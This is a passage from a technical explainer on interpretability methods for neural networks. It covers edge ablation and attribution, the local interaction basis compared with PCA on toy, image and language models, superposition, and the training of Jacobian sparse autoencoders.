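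3. Put the saved values together into one activation vector, run the rest of the network on it, and measure the accuracy or loss.

4. If the result is within a chosen tolerance of the original network's, try a smaller $k$, and otherwise a larger one. Each trial halves the remaining range until it reaches the smallest $k$ that passes.

In the toy layer with weight rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), the input $(1,1)$ gives $(4,4)$. If we keep only the two strong edges, the first neuron receives $(1,0)$ and the second receives $(0,1)$, so the output is $(3,3)$. This takes two runs because the neurons no longer have the same input.

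In general, the second step takes one run for each distinct set of permitted inputs, so it may need one per downstream feature. Two layers with 768 features each have 589,824 possible edges, so the search takes about 20 trials of up to 768 runs each, or up to roughly 15,000 runs per batch of data. Each run is short because it only covers the part of the network between the two layers.

Ranking the edges by their individual effects on the loss would take 589,824 forward passes, whereas integrated gradients with five points on the path takes 3,840 backward passes, one for each downstream feature at each point. This difference is the main practical reason to rank edges by attribution and use ablation only as a check. For a handful of effects, however, it is better to run the network directly. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) timed 48 changes to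 individual latents at one token. Recomputing their effects exactly took 2.9 milliseconds on an A100 GPU, while a derivative-based prediction took 10.3 milliseconds.

The search assumes that removing more edges always does more harm. This can fail if two edges carry $+1$ and $-1$ to the same feature, since removing one changes the feature and removing both does not. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) avoid the assumption by measuring the damage at 35 edge counts and condensing the whole curve into the SCALAR score. They apply the method to sparse autoencoders by letting $F$ decode the upstream latents, run the model, and encode the result into downstream latents. They approximated the integral with five points and used 576 data points. A second random sample gave almost the same edges.

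### Looking for modules

Bushnaq and colleagues also wanted to find modules, groups of features that interact mostly with each other and might correspond to separate circuits. Ideally, one could cut a module off from the rest of the network by removing only a few features. Finding the smallest such cut is expensive, so they use the Leiden algorithm, a fast method for finding communities in graphs. It searches for the grouping with the highest modularity,

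$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{u,v}\Big(w_{uv}-\frac{k_uk_v}{2m}\Big)\,\delta(c_u,c_v).$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge between features $u$ and $v$, $k_u$ is the total weight of the edges at $u$, and $m$ is the total weight in the graph. The factor $\delta(c_u,c_v)$ is 1 if the two features are in the same module and 0 otherwise. The score compares the weight inside modules with the weight expected if the same features had connected at random. For example, in a graph of two layers with two features each, grouping each feature with its counterpart in the other layer gives $Q=0.5$ if the only edges are between counterparts, each with weight 1, and $Q=0$ if all four possible edges have weight 1.

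The weights are logarithms,

$$w_{ij}=\log\frac{E_{ij}}{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the smallest edge that the ablation test had to keep. With $\epsilon=0.01$, an edge of size 1 has a weight of 4.6 and an edge of size 0.1 has a weight of 2.3, so two edges of size 0.1 tie modules together as firmly as one of size 1. The logarithm comes from the theory of degeneracy, which suggests that constraints imposed by separate connections between modules add up in roughly this way.

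Modularity counts the edges between modules, which is a crude substitute for counting the features that connect them. If one feature feeds into 50 features in another module, removing that feature separates the modules, but modularity counts 50 edges between them. The number of modules also depends on a resolution setting that multiplies the expected edge weight in the modularity formula. Bushnaq and colleagues call the analysis a proof of concept and found that it doesn't work reliably even on small networks trained for modular addition.

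### Large edges that don't matter

The ablation test finds a small set of edges only if the edges with small values are the unimportant ones. But an edge measures influence on a feature in the next layer, not on the network's output. Rescaling a downstream feature and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate changes the size of every edge into that feature without changing the network's function. LIB's final rescaling helps correct for this, but PCA has no equivalent step. A PCA graph may therefore need more edges partly because the test removes them in a worse order, even if its features are no more densely connected than LIB's.

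Like the averages that LIB uses to rank directions, the root mean square gives more weight to frequent effects than to rare ones. Apollo Research's answer, in the comments on the post, was to set the threshold low enough to include edges that matter on only a few inputs. A threshold that low also keeps many weak edges.

A single number per edge also can't show how edges depend on each other. In the product example, removing $a$ or $b$ alone lowers the output by 6, and removing both also lowers it by 6. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines the interaction of two edges as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. Here the joint effect is a reduction of 6 and the separate reductions sum to 12, so the interaction has size 6, as large as the output.

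TopK autoencoders cause a further problem, because a latent's value jumps when it enters or leaves the top $k$. Li zeroed single latents in five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, and in 74–89% of cases this changed which latents were active in the next layer. Ordinary derivative-based edges miss these changes. For one pair on the small model Pythia-70M, the median error of their predictions was 0.74 times the size of the true change (predicting no change would give 1). When Li added the predicted changes to every latent's score and applied TopK again, the error fell to 0.12. For a pair of ReLU autoencoders, whose latents don't jump, the error was 0.075 without any correction.

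Integrated gradients doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose a latent equals its score when the score is above 1 and is zero otherwise. As the score rises from 0 to 1.5, the derivative is zero for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the rest, so the attribution is 0.5 instead of 1.5. Completeness fails because integrating the derivative leaves out the jump at 1. Li avoided this by integrating the scores before TopK and selecting afterwards, which almost eliminated the error on autoencoders trained for the study.

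But an edge can predict latents more accurately without predicting the model's behaviour more accurately. In a test on subject-verb agreement, Li put the predicted latents back into Pythia-70M and measured how well they predicted the change in output. The average error was 0.285 for the more accurate latent predictions, 0.146 for the ordinary predictions, and 0.237 for assuming no change. The test left out the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which changes in the opposite direction when latents jump and cancels much of their effect.

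Other ways of ranking edges may work better. Arora and colleagues compared rankings for edges between MLP neurons and found that RelP, a gradient method that treats some of the network's nonlinear parts as constants, identified more faithful edges than integrated gradients with ten points. Comparing a ranking with random sets of edges also helps show whether it beats chance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit did better than all of its random sets.

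### Unnatural activations and the choice of zero

Removing an edge means replacing a feature's value, and the result depends on the replacement. LIB and PCA features are centred, so setting one to zero sets it to its average over the dataset. This is milder than zeroing a neuron that is always positive, but it can still create a combination of values that the network never produces. Suppose a layer represents the days of the week as points on a circle around the origin. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and average zero, but zeroing one moves most of the points inside the circle, where the later layers have had no training. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say the technique seems to work in practice.

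Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how much the replacement can matter. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions. Setting that edge to zero breaks the model, which makes the edge look essential, but replacing its value with the value from another input has no effect, because the positions are the same in every input. They also retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that picks the right name to complete a sentence. In the original test, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name, but other reasonable ways of running the test gave scores above 100% or below zero.

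Integrated gradients has the same difficulty at the start of its path. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that choosing a baseline requires an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. With folded biases, the path starts where even the constant coordinate is zero, which never happens in the real network. The starting point also changes the credits. In the product example, $a$ gets 2 and $b$ gets 3 if the path starts at $(1,1)$ instead of $(0,0)$.

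The attributions no longer fit together across layers if the baseline is the average activation, although that may seem a more natural choice. This is because a layer's output at its average input can differ from its average output. For example, if a ReLU neuron receives $+1$ on half of the inputs and $-1$ on the other half, its average input is 0 and its average output is 0.5, but its output at the average input is 0. Apollo Research had no principled way to choose a baseline.

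### Tolerances, counts and percentages

The number of edges that must be kept depends on the tolerance. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the cross-entropy loss to rise by 0.1, which corresponds to a drop of about 10% in the probability of the correct token (as a geometric mean). They call this threshold arbitrary and the increase relatively large. A different threshold can reverse a comparison between bases if one degrades slowly at first and then quickly. Fillingham and colleagues found autoencoders whose curves cross in this way, so it is better to report the whole curve.

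Even with a fixed tolerance, the number of edges and the percentage of possible edges can rank two bases differently. Here is an invented example:

| Basis | Features per layer | Possible edges | Edges needed | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| B | 40 | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| A with 30 dead features added per layer | 40 | 1,600 | 30 | 1.9% |

Basis A needs fewer edges than B but a larger share of its possible edges. Adding features that are always zero to A cuts that share from 30% to 1.9%, below B's, without changing the computation. Raw counts instead favour small dictionaries, even when every feature in one layer connects to every feature in the next. When Fillingham and colleagues compared real autoencoders, one design was sparser by count and the other by percentage. Dictionary size matters little in comparisons between LIB and PCA, because both have about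 as many features as the layer has dimensions.

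## How the local interaction basis performed on toy and language models

LIB adds a second rotation and a rescaling to PCA. To test whether these additions help, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the two bases on small transformers trained to add numbers, small image classifiers and two language models. For each network, they computed both bases, measured the edges between adjacent layers, and removed edges until performance dropped. LIB clearly beat PCA on the image classifiers, had mixed results on addition, and made little difference on the language models.

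### Modular addition

The first task is to compute $x+y$ modulo 113, the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Bushnaq and colleagues used a transformer with one block, a residual stream of width 128, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained five networks from different random seeds on 30% of the $113^2=12{,}769$ possible input pairs. All five learned to give the correct answer for every pair, including those not used in training.

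Researchers already know roughly how such networks solve the task, which makes it a good test. The network places each number on a circle by computing the cosine and sine of $2\pi kx/113$ for a few frequencies $k$. It then combines the circles for $x$ and $y$, using identities such as $\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B$, and gives each possible answer $a$ a score that is roughly proportional to

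$$\sum_k\cos\frac{2\pi k(x+y-a)}{113}.$$

Every term is largest when $a$ is the right answer. Using several frequencies makes the peak sharper. A good basis should separate these frequencies, at least before the attention layer, because multiplying two different frequencies produces terms the algorithm doesn't use.

One expected advantage of LIB is that it ignores directions that vary a lot but have no effect later. To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues counted how many of the first 25 features between the attention and MLP layers in each network had visible incoming edges but no visible outgoing ones. They report 3 such features under LIB and about 14 under PCA, although the PCA features they list add up to 15. Six of the PCA features come from a single network.

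The count favours LIB because LIB sorts features by their effect on the next layer, so its first 25 are the least likely to lack outgoing edges, while PCA sorts by variance. Still, the PCA features show that the residual stream in these networks carries leftover information with enough variance to rank among the top 25 components. PCA had many more irrelevant features in the last layer before the output, but Bushnaq and colleagues regard that failure as fairly trivial. Only a linear map follows that layer, so one could run PCA after the map instead.

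LIB's features were not clearly easier to interpret than PCA's. For the top ten features in each of three layers, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much of each feature's variance a single frequency term explains. In the five networks, 14, 13, 18, 16 and 13 LIB features exceeded 90%, compared with 16, 13, 18, 16 and 5 PCA features. LIB had more such features only in the last network. In the other four combined, PCA had slightly more, 63 to 61.

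Across the attention layer, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA to keep 99.9% accuracy in all five networks. This would happen by chance about once in 32 times if the two bases were equally good, and Bushnaq and colleagues call it tentative evidence. Across the MLP layer, LIB needed fewer edges in only three networks, and PCA needed fewer in the other two.

Both bases describe these networks with very few edges. In one network, LIB needed 133 of 16,384 possible edges across attention and 82 edges across the MLP. The global variant, which uses derivatives of the final layer instead of the next one, needed 131 and 82. The two variants' features also looked much alike, and neither graph was clearly easier to read.

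In the network with the simplest graph, the modules mostly matched the three main frequencies (49, 38 and 36), but only after Bushnaq and colleagues lowered the resolution setting from 1 to 0.5. The modules in the other networks were less clean.

### Image classifiers

LIB did best on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks with two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons each. The networks reached 46.6–48.4% accuracy, slightly above the 41% of a linear classifier on the raw pixels and far below the 87% of a basic convolutional network. They probably rely on simple cues such as hue and brightness.

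For every pair of adjacent layers in every network, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. About 25 edges per pair were enough, compared with 3,600 possible edges between the two hidden layers alone. Part of LIB's advantage at the input comes from dropping pixel directions that the network doesn't respond to. An image has 3,072 pixel values, but the 60 neurons in the first hidden layer can respond to at most 60 directions among them. PCA instead ranks pixel directions by how much they vary across photographs.

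In each layer, LIB also found a single direction that accounted for most of the distinction between animals and vehicles. (CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, although Bushnaq and colleagues write five and five.) They measured how well a direction separates the two groups by its AUROC, the probability that a random picture from one group scores higher than a random picture from the other, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The LIB direction in the final layer scored 0.932, almost as high as the 0.946 obtained by adding up the whole model's output probabilities for each group. PCA spread the distinction over several directions.

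The group label explained only 54% of the variance along this direction. The other 46% could be noise, or the direction could have a second function. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the direction's value on each image with the average value for that image's true group. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

The edit gives the network part of the correct answer, so the higher accuracy doesn't make it a better classifier. The original model put 88.2% of the images in the right group and 47.6% in the right class, so it picked the right class for about 54% of the images whose group it got right. If a perfect hint about the group let it do equally well on all images, its accuracy would be about 54.0%, close to the measured result. The network therefore seems to use this direction to distinguish animals from vehicles. The edit also erased the unexplained 46% of the variance with no obvious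 harm, which suggests that most of it was noise. A direction fitted to the labels might pass the same test, but LIB found this one without being given any labels.

### GPT-2 small and TinyStories

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied LIB to GPT-2 small and to TinyStories-1M, whose residual stream has only 64 dimensions, removing as many edges as they could without raising the loss by more than 0.1. In GPT-2 small, they could remove 80–95% of the edges with either LIB or PCA. LIB usually allowed slightly more removals in the MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the differences were noisy. In TinyStories-1M, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. Results were mixed for the layers that make up the normalization step, but these layers are so simple that both bases describe them with few edges.

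Removing 80–95% of the edges between two layers with 768 features each still leaves between 29,000 and 118,000 edges. Even the small advantage over PCA may come partly from LIB's rescaling, which helps the test remove edges in a better order. Rescaling PCA features in a similar way would show how much the rotation itself contributes.

The LIB features were no clearer than PCA's. In the sixth block of GPT-2 small, a token's position in the text explains about 97% of the variance in the first four LIB directions. One direction separates the first token from all others, one grows steadily with position, and the other two rise and fall like sine waves. These directions are easy to interpret, but PCA finds very similar ones.

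For the other directions, Bushnaq and colleagues looked at passages with the highest, lowest and intermediate values. Feature 105 was one of the easier directions to interpret. Its highest values fell on the first token of surnames and brand names, as in "Ted Nugent" and "Tupperware", but it was also active on other tokens. Feature 109 had its highest values on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H. Neither explanation fits the passages with intermediate values, so the top examples may be outliers. Of three further directions picked at random, two had no clear meaning, and the third was related to watching only at its most negative values.

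The graph mostly confirmed known facts about GPT-2. For example, the direction for the first token strongly influences the variance that the normalization step computes, because GPT-2 gives that token an unusually large activation. Two of the positional directions had strong edges to most of the attention layer's output features, as one would expect when attention depends on position. The other edges across attention and MLP layers were dense, and Bushnaq and colleagues had little success interpreting them and found no modules.

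In a forum summary, Apollo Research described this as "mostly a negative result". It reported there that LIB didn't make the edges in GPT-2 small any sparser than PCA did, a slightly more negative assessment than the paper's.

Bushnaq and colleagues used PCA as the only baseline because LIB is meant to be an improved PCA. They say sparse autoencoder features are subjectively easier to interpret than LIB's, but they didn't measure this or count edges between autoencoder latents. So the experiments show that derivatives added little to PCA on language models, but not what derivatives would add to an overcomplete dictionary.

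### Three features in a plane

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB failed on language models because it assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. One of them gave the same explanation in the forum comments, guessing that "sparse, overcomplete representations really are a thing". A three-feature example, similar to the five-feature pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, shows how superposition affects the method.

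Let the layer be a plane, and let its three features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,0),\qquad d_2=\Big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big),\qquad d_3=\Big(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big).$$

Exactly one feature is active at a time, each on a third of the inputs, so the activation $x$ is always one of these three vectors. The next layer has three outputs, $y_k=\mathrm{ReLU}(d_k^{\top}x)$. When feature 1 is active, the outputs receive $1$, $-\frac12$ and $-\frac12$, and the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. Each output therefore responds only to its own feature.

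The Jacobian then has a single non-zero row, which is $d_k^{\top}$ when feature $k$ is active. Pooling the three inputs gives

$$M=\frac13\sum_k d_kd_k^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every direction in the plane has the same eigenvalue, so the rotation that LIB chooses is arbitrary. PCA's is too, because the covariance matrix of the activations is also $0.5\,I$. (Whitening rescales both axes equally, so leaving it out changes nothing here.)

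No other rotation would help much. With two axes and three outputs there are six possible connections. An output has no connection to an axis only if its direction is perpendicular to that axis and so lies along the other one. Since no two of the three directions are parallel or perpendicular, at most one of them can lie along an axis. If that is $d_1$, the derivatives of the outputs, each taken while its own feature is active, are

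$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-\frac12&\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\\-\frac12&-\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix},$$

with five non-zero entries. Every orthonormal basis therefore needs at least five of the six connections. Axes that are not at right angles can reduce the number to four. A dictionary with one entry for each of the three directions needs only three, one from each entry to its own output.

This count of three depends on the features being sparse. While feature 1 is active, the derivative of $y_1$ with respect to either of the other two entries is $-\frac12$, because switching that entry on would lower $y_1$. These connections are left out of the count only because an attribution multiplies the derivative by the entry's value, which is zero. If the features were often active together, the dictionary would need more edges.

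Five connections are also only a few more than three, and an ablation test could miss the difference. Suppose we keep only the edge from the horizontal axis to $y_1$ and the edges from the vertical axis to the other two outputs. The active output is then 1 for the first feature and 0.75 for the other two, and the remaining outputs stay at zero. With these three edges, the network would pass a test that only checks which output is largest.

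The gap is much wider in high dimensions. If $n$ features point in random directions in a $d$-dimensional space and each has its own output, a dictionary needs about $n$ edges and an orthonormal basis needs about $nd$. For 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, that is 10,000 edges compared to 7.7 million. Dropping the smaller edges also no longer works well, because a random direction is spread over many coordinates. The largest 12% of its coordinates hold only about half of its squared length, and about 44% are needed to reach 90%.

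Superposition would thus explain both why LIB did about as well as PCA and why the edges stayed dense. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) supports the idea that layers have room for so many features. It proves that the number of features a layer can store and read out linearly grows exponentially with its number of neurons, but it doesn't show how much of this capacity GPT-2 uses.

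The negative result can't establish superposition by itself, because LIB can also fail when two orthogonal features matter equally, even though a basis with sparse connections exists in that case. Searching directly for the rotation that needs the fewest edges would be one way to distinguish the two cases. If even the best rotation left the edges dense, that would be much stronger evidence that no suitable basis exists.

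### Other explanations

On modular addition, LIB's features were no purer than PCA's, and its advantage across the MLP layer was unreliable. Superposition is unlikely to explain these disappointing results, because a handful of frequencies, each with a few sine and cosine directions, fits easily into 128 dimensions. The cause could be ties between equally important features, or it could be groups of neurons that always fire together, which the theory treats as a source of redundancy but LIB ignores. Apollo Research later wrote in its one-year update that it had tried to scale the project to large models before it was certain enough about toy models.

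Bushnaq and colleagues may have used too little data for GPT-2 small. They collected Jacobians on about a twentieth as many tokens as for TinyStories-1M, yet a pooled matrix for 768 features has about 295,000 distinct entries, roughly 140 times as many as one for 64 features. Sampling noise mixes directions with similar eigenvalues, and a matrix with 768 eigenvalues may well have many that are close together.

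Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that LIB's better results on TinyStories could come from the smaller model or the larger dataset. They didn't repeat the GPT-2 experiment with more data because even an increase in removable edges from 80% to 90% would have been too small for their purposes. At the speed they report, matching the size of the TinyStories dataset would have taken roughly 500 GPU-hours. A test that needs less compute would be to recompute the TinyStories basis on much less data and see whether its advantage disappears.

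More data might well make LIB sparser on GPT-2 small. But it probably wouldn't make the graph easy to understand, because Apollo Research had plenty of data for TinyStories and still found no interpretable features or modules there.

Saturated attention is unlikely to be the main cause of the dense edges. Derivatives may miss important features when a softmax is nearly flat, but this applies only to attention layers, and the edges across GPT-2's MLP layers, which contain no softmax, were also dense. Using gradients along a path also gave similar results.

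The GPT-2 graphs have features before and after each MLP layer but none at its hidden neurons, which may make sparse connections harder to find. In Llama, Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits among an MLP's hidden neurons than in the coordinates of its output, and results from two Gemma 2 models further support this pattern. LIB might therefore give better results at the hidden layer, though the neurons there would be a stronger baseline than PCA.

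Their result is compatible with the one on GPT-2, because a circuit for subject-verb agreement only has to work on sentences that test it, while LIB's graph has to preserve the loss on ordinary text, which draws on many skills. If there were 1,000 skills and each needed its own 100 edges between two layers, the graph would need 100,000 edges, which is within the range that remained in GPT-2 small, even though each prediction used only a few. A graph for all text could therefore be dense even in the best possible basis or dictionary. Counting the edges used on each input would help show whether the density comes from the variety of skills or from a poor basis or dictionary.

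Some features have more than one dimension. The two wavelike directions in GPT-2 are easier to understand as a pair, because together they place each token on a circle. Similarly, each frequency in modular addition needs both a cosine and a sine, and any two perpendicular axes in their plane describe it equally well. Bushnaq and colleagues mention that a layer might divide into several subspaces, only some of which have more features than dimensions.

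*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces in GPT-2 small using activations alone. It interprets each subspace by finding other tokens whose activations are similar within it. For one occurrence of the token "a", different subspaces encoded the current token, its position, the previous token and the topic. Most of the subspaces examined had a consistent meaning. Some of LIB's uninterpretable directions could therefore be arbitrary axes within meaningful subspaces. But a subspace can itself contain superposition, so both explanations may be partly right.

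### Whether a layer has a single basis

Later layers may still be useful for choosing features, even though LIB failed. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post from Apollo Research, argues that methods that analyse one layer's activations in isolation tend to find features of the data instead of features that the model uses. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Training a sparse autoencoder favours four latents, one for each combination, because then only one is active at a time. If the next layer responds to colour and shape separately, two variables describe the computation better, but the activations alone don't show this.

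The post also describes ten ReLU neurons that together approximate $x^2$. The next layer takes one weighted sum of the ten, so only one direction in their ten-dimensional space affects it. PCA of the activations will probably not find that direction. A commenter pointed out that PCA of the gradients finds it immediately, because every gradient is a multiple of the weights in the sum. LIB would find it for the same reason.

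The method has a problem when a layer computes many such functions at once. In the post's example, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons, and write the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Every gradient passes through that stream, so the gradients span at most 10,000 of the 40,000 directions. LIB could drop the rest, but the remaining 10,000 are too few to give each of the 80,000 functions its own direction. According to the post, joint PCA of activations and gradients is one of the methods that use more of the relevant information, but probably no published method in its basic form handles all of the post's counterexamples.

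Even an overcomplete dictionary may not suit every output computed from a layer. Suppose the three-feature example had a fourth output that copies the horizontal coordinate. This output needs one edge from the horizontal axis but three from the dictionary, because all three features have a horizontal component. The dictionary still gives sparser connections than the axes to the first three outputs. A network may contain both kinds of output, in which case no single description of the layer keeps all of its connections sparse.

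Another commenter on Apollo Research's summary discussed a tension between superposition and the theory behind LIB. The commenter saw no logical contradiction in the best basis being undercomplete for the weights (fewer directions than dimensions) but overcomplete for the activations (more directions than dimensions). But if both are true, the network must have a rather special relationship to its data, which could be fragile.

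The three-feature example works because the data never activate two features together. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the activation is $d_1+d_2=-d_3$, and each of their outputs drops from 1 to $\frac12$. The weights haven't changed, but the three outputs no longer match the feature values. An overcomplete description therefore depends on which features occur together in the data as well as on the weights.

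The team has since moved from decomposing activations to decomposing weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) split the parameters of toy networks into components, only a few of which are needed for any given input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the approach more scalable and less sensitive to its settings. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq and colleagues) extends the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its components are about as interpretable as the latents of transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate a layer's computation.

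## Training Jacobian sparse autoencoders

The local interaction basis can't give a layer more features than it has dimensions. Jacobian sparse autoencoders (JSAEs), which Farnik and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, also use derivatives to choose features, but they allow an overcomplete dictionary. A JSAE is a pair of TopK autoencoders, one for an MLP layer's input vectors and one for its output vectors. Gradient descent trains both at once, with a penalty on the Jacobian between their latents.

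### The objective

Let $x$ be the MLP's input for one token and $y$ its output. Each autoencoder has an encoder, $e_x$ or $e_y$, which ends with the TopK step, and a decoder, $d_x$ or $d_y$. The following function turns input latents $s_x$ into output latents:

$$F(s_x)=e_y\Big(\mathrm{MLP}\big(d_x(\tau_k(s_x))\big)\Big).$$

The function from input latents to output latents applies TopK (written $\tau_k$), decodes the latents into a vector, runs the MLP on that vector, and encodes the MLP's output. The input latents have already been through TopK, so $\tau_k$ doesn't change their values, but it does change the function's derivatives.

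One training step goes as follows.

1. Run the language model on some text and store $x$ and $y$ for every token.

2. Encode $x$ and $y$ into latents $s_x$ and $s_y$, keeping the $k$ largest of each, and decode these into the reconstructions $\hat x$ and $\hat y$.

3. Compute the derivatives $J_{ij}=\partial F_i/\partial s_{x,j}$ between the active latents.

4. Compute the loss
$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|.$$

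5. Update both autoencoders, then rescale every decoder column to length 1.

At most $k^2$ entries of $J$ are non-zero, so the last term is $\lambda$ times the average absolute value of an entry between active latents. With $\lambda=0$, the procedure trains two ordinary autoencoders independently.

The toy layer with weight rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) shows why the penalty uses absolute values instead of squares. At the input $(1,1)$, changing from the neuron basis to the SVD basis turns the Jacobian into a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 2. The sum of squares stays at 20 because rotations preserve it, but the sum of absolute values falls from 8 to 6. At the input $(1,-0.5)$, the same change raises the sum of absolute values from 4 to 6. If the data contain only these two inputs, the average penalty is lower for the rotated features when $(1,1)$ makes up more than half of the data.

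LIB can't make this trade-off because it doesn't measure sparsity. In an earlier example, a weak effect on half of the inputs made LIB turn the axes by 45 degrees and double the number of strong edges. The average sum of absolute values is 1.10 in the original coordinates and 1.48 in the rotated ones, so the JSAE penalty is lower for the sparser description. But gradient descent may still find a dictionary that is far from the best one.

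### Computing only the active block

The Jacobian's size is the obvious obstacle. With 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, it has $1{,}000\times32{,}000^2$ entries, or about a trillion. But with $k=32$, at most 1,024 entries per token can be non-zero, or about a million for the whole batch.

Without the extra $\tau_k$ in $F$, the derivative with respect to an inactive input latent would usually be nonzero, and all 32,000 columns would count. Farnik and colleagues justify leaving out the inactive latents' columns on the grounds that switching on a 33rd latent would create a state that the TopK autoencoder can't produce. But because the penalty treats the set of active latents as fixed, it misses the jumps that Li measured, where a change to one latent alters which latents are active in the next layer.

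The chain rule gives the remaining entries in closed form. For a GPT-2-style MLP,

$$z=W_1\hat x+b_1,\qquad y=W_2\,\phi(z)+b_2,$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function, such as GELU. Going from an input latent to an output latent, the derivatives are:

- from latent $j$ to $\hat x$, column $j$ of the input decoder $W_x^{\text{dec}}$
- from $\hat x$ to $z$, the matrix $W_1$
- from $z$ to $\phi(z)$, the slopes $\phi'(z)$ on the diagonal of a matrix
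- from $\phi(z)$ to $y$, the matrix $W_2$
- from $y$ to latent $i$, row $i$ of the output encoder $W_y^{\text{enc}}$

If we keep only the rows and columns of active latents, the product is a $k\times k$ matrix:

$$J^{\text{active}}=\big(W_{y,\text{active}}^{\text{enc}}W_2\big)\;\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(z)\big)\;\big(W_1W_{x,\text{active}}^{\text{dec}}\big).$$

Each entry is a sum over the hidden neurons, $J_{ij}=\sum_\ell a_{i\ell}\,\phi'(z_\ell)\,b_{\ell j}$, where $b_{\ell j}$ is the weight from input latent $j$ to neuron $\ell$ and $a_{i\ell}$ is the weight from that neuron to output latent $i$. An entry can therefore be close to zero either because no neuron connects the two latents or because the contributions of many neurons cancel. The penalty is equally low in both cases, but contributions that cancel on one token may not cancel on another, where the slopes $\phi'(z_\ell)$ are different.

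The closed-form formula for the Jacobian takes three matrix multiplications and some elementwise operations. Computing the Jacobian by automatic differentiation would take $k$ backward passes, and training would then have to differentiate through all of them. Because the formula is an ordinary expression in the weights, one backward pass gives its gradient.

Only the slopes and the choice of active latents depend on the token, so one can multiply the full encoder by $W_2$, and $W_1$ by the full decoder, once per batch, then look up the rows and columns that each token needs. This takes fewer multiplications than computing the products separately for each token when the batch has more than $n/k$ tokens, where $n$ is the number of latents. For Pythia-70m with 16,384 latents and $k=32$, this threshold is 512 tokens.

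Farnik and colleagues timed ten training runs each for JSAE pairs and single ordinary autoencoders on Pythia-70m, using 100 million tokens and an RTX 3090 GPU. A JSAE pair took 72 minutes on average, and a single ordinary autoencoder took 33. Training two ordinary autoencoders separately would take about 66 minutes, so the penalty seems to add little time. It may add somewhat more than this comparison suggests, because two ordinary autoencoders trained together could share the computation of running the language model.

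### Rescaled latents and moving targets

Keeping the decoder columns at length 1 prevents training from lowering the Jacobian penalty just by rescaling the latents. If we multiply the values of all input latents by 10 and divide their decoder columns by 10, the reconstruction $\hat x$ and the set of active latents stay the same, but every Jacobian entry becomes ten times smaller. Dividing the output latents by 10 and multiplying their decoder columns by 10 shrinks the entries by another factor of ten. The penalty would then fall to a hundredth, even though the same features influence each other as before. With unit-length columns, either rescaling would spoil the reconstruction.

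The second design choice concerns what the MLP receives during training. Farnik and colleagues initially ran it on the reconstruction $\hat x$, so the output autoencoder learned from $\mathrm{MLP}(\hat x)$. Every update to the input autoencoder then changed the data for the output autoencoder. Early in training, when $\hat x$ was still meaningless, the output autoencoder had nothing useful to learn from, and the Jacobian penalty carried this instability back to the input autoencoder. They therefore switched to $y=\mathrm{MLP}(x)$, using the true activations. (The printed equation for the new set-up feeds $x$ to the output encoder instead of $y$, which must be a misprint.)

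This is more stable, and it trains both autoencoders on vectors that occur in the model. But no term in the loss now compares $F(s_x)$ with $s_y$. If the MLP responds to some part of $x$ that the input autoencoder fails to reconstruct, the output latents will depend on something that has no edge in the graph. There is also a small ambiguity in how to implement the method. The definition of $F$ evaluates the slopes $\phi'(z)$ at $\hat x$, but training has already computed $z$ at $x$. Reusing that value saves a pass through the MLP but gives the derivatives at a slightly different point.

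The other settings are fairly standard. Farnik and colleagues trained each pair on 300 million tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset, with $k=32$ and 32 or 64 times as many latents as dimensions. Each decoder started as the transpose of its encoder. The learning rate peaked at $5\times10^{-4}$, and $\lambda$ rose from zero over the first 5% of training. They give the batch size as 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens, but training on 300 million tokens would then take only 36 steps, so the 4,096 probably refers to tokens.

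### Choosing λ

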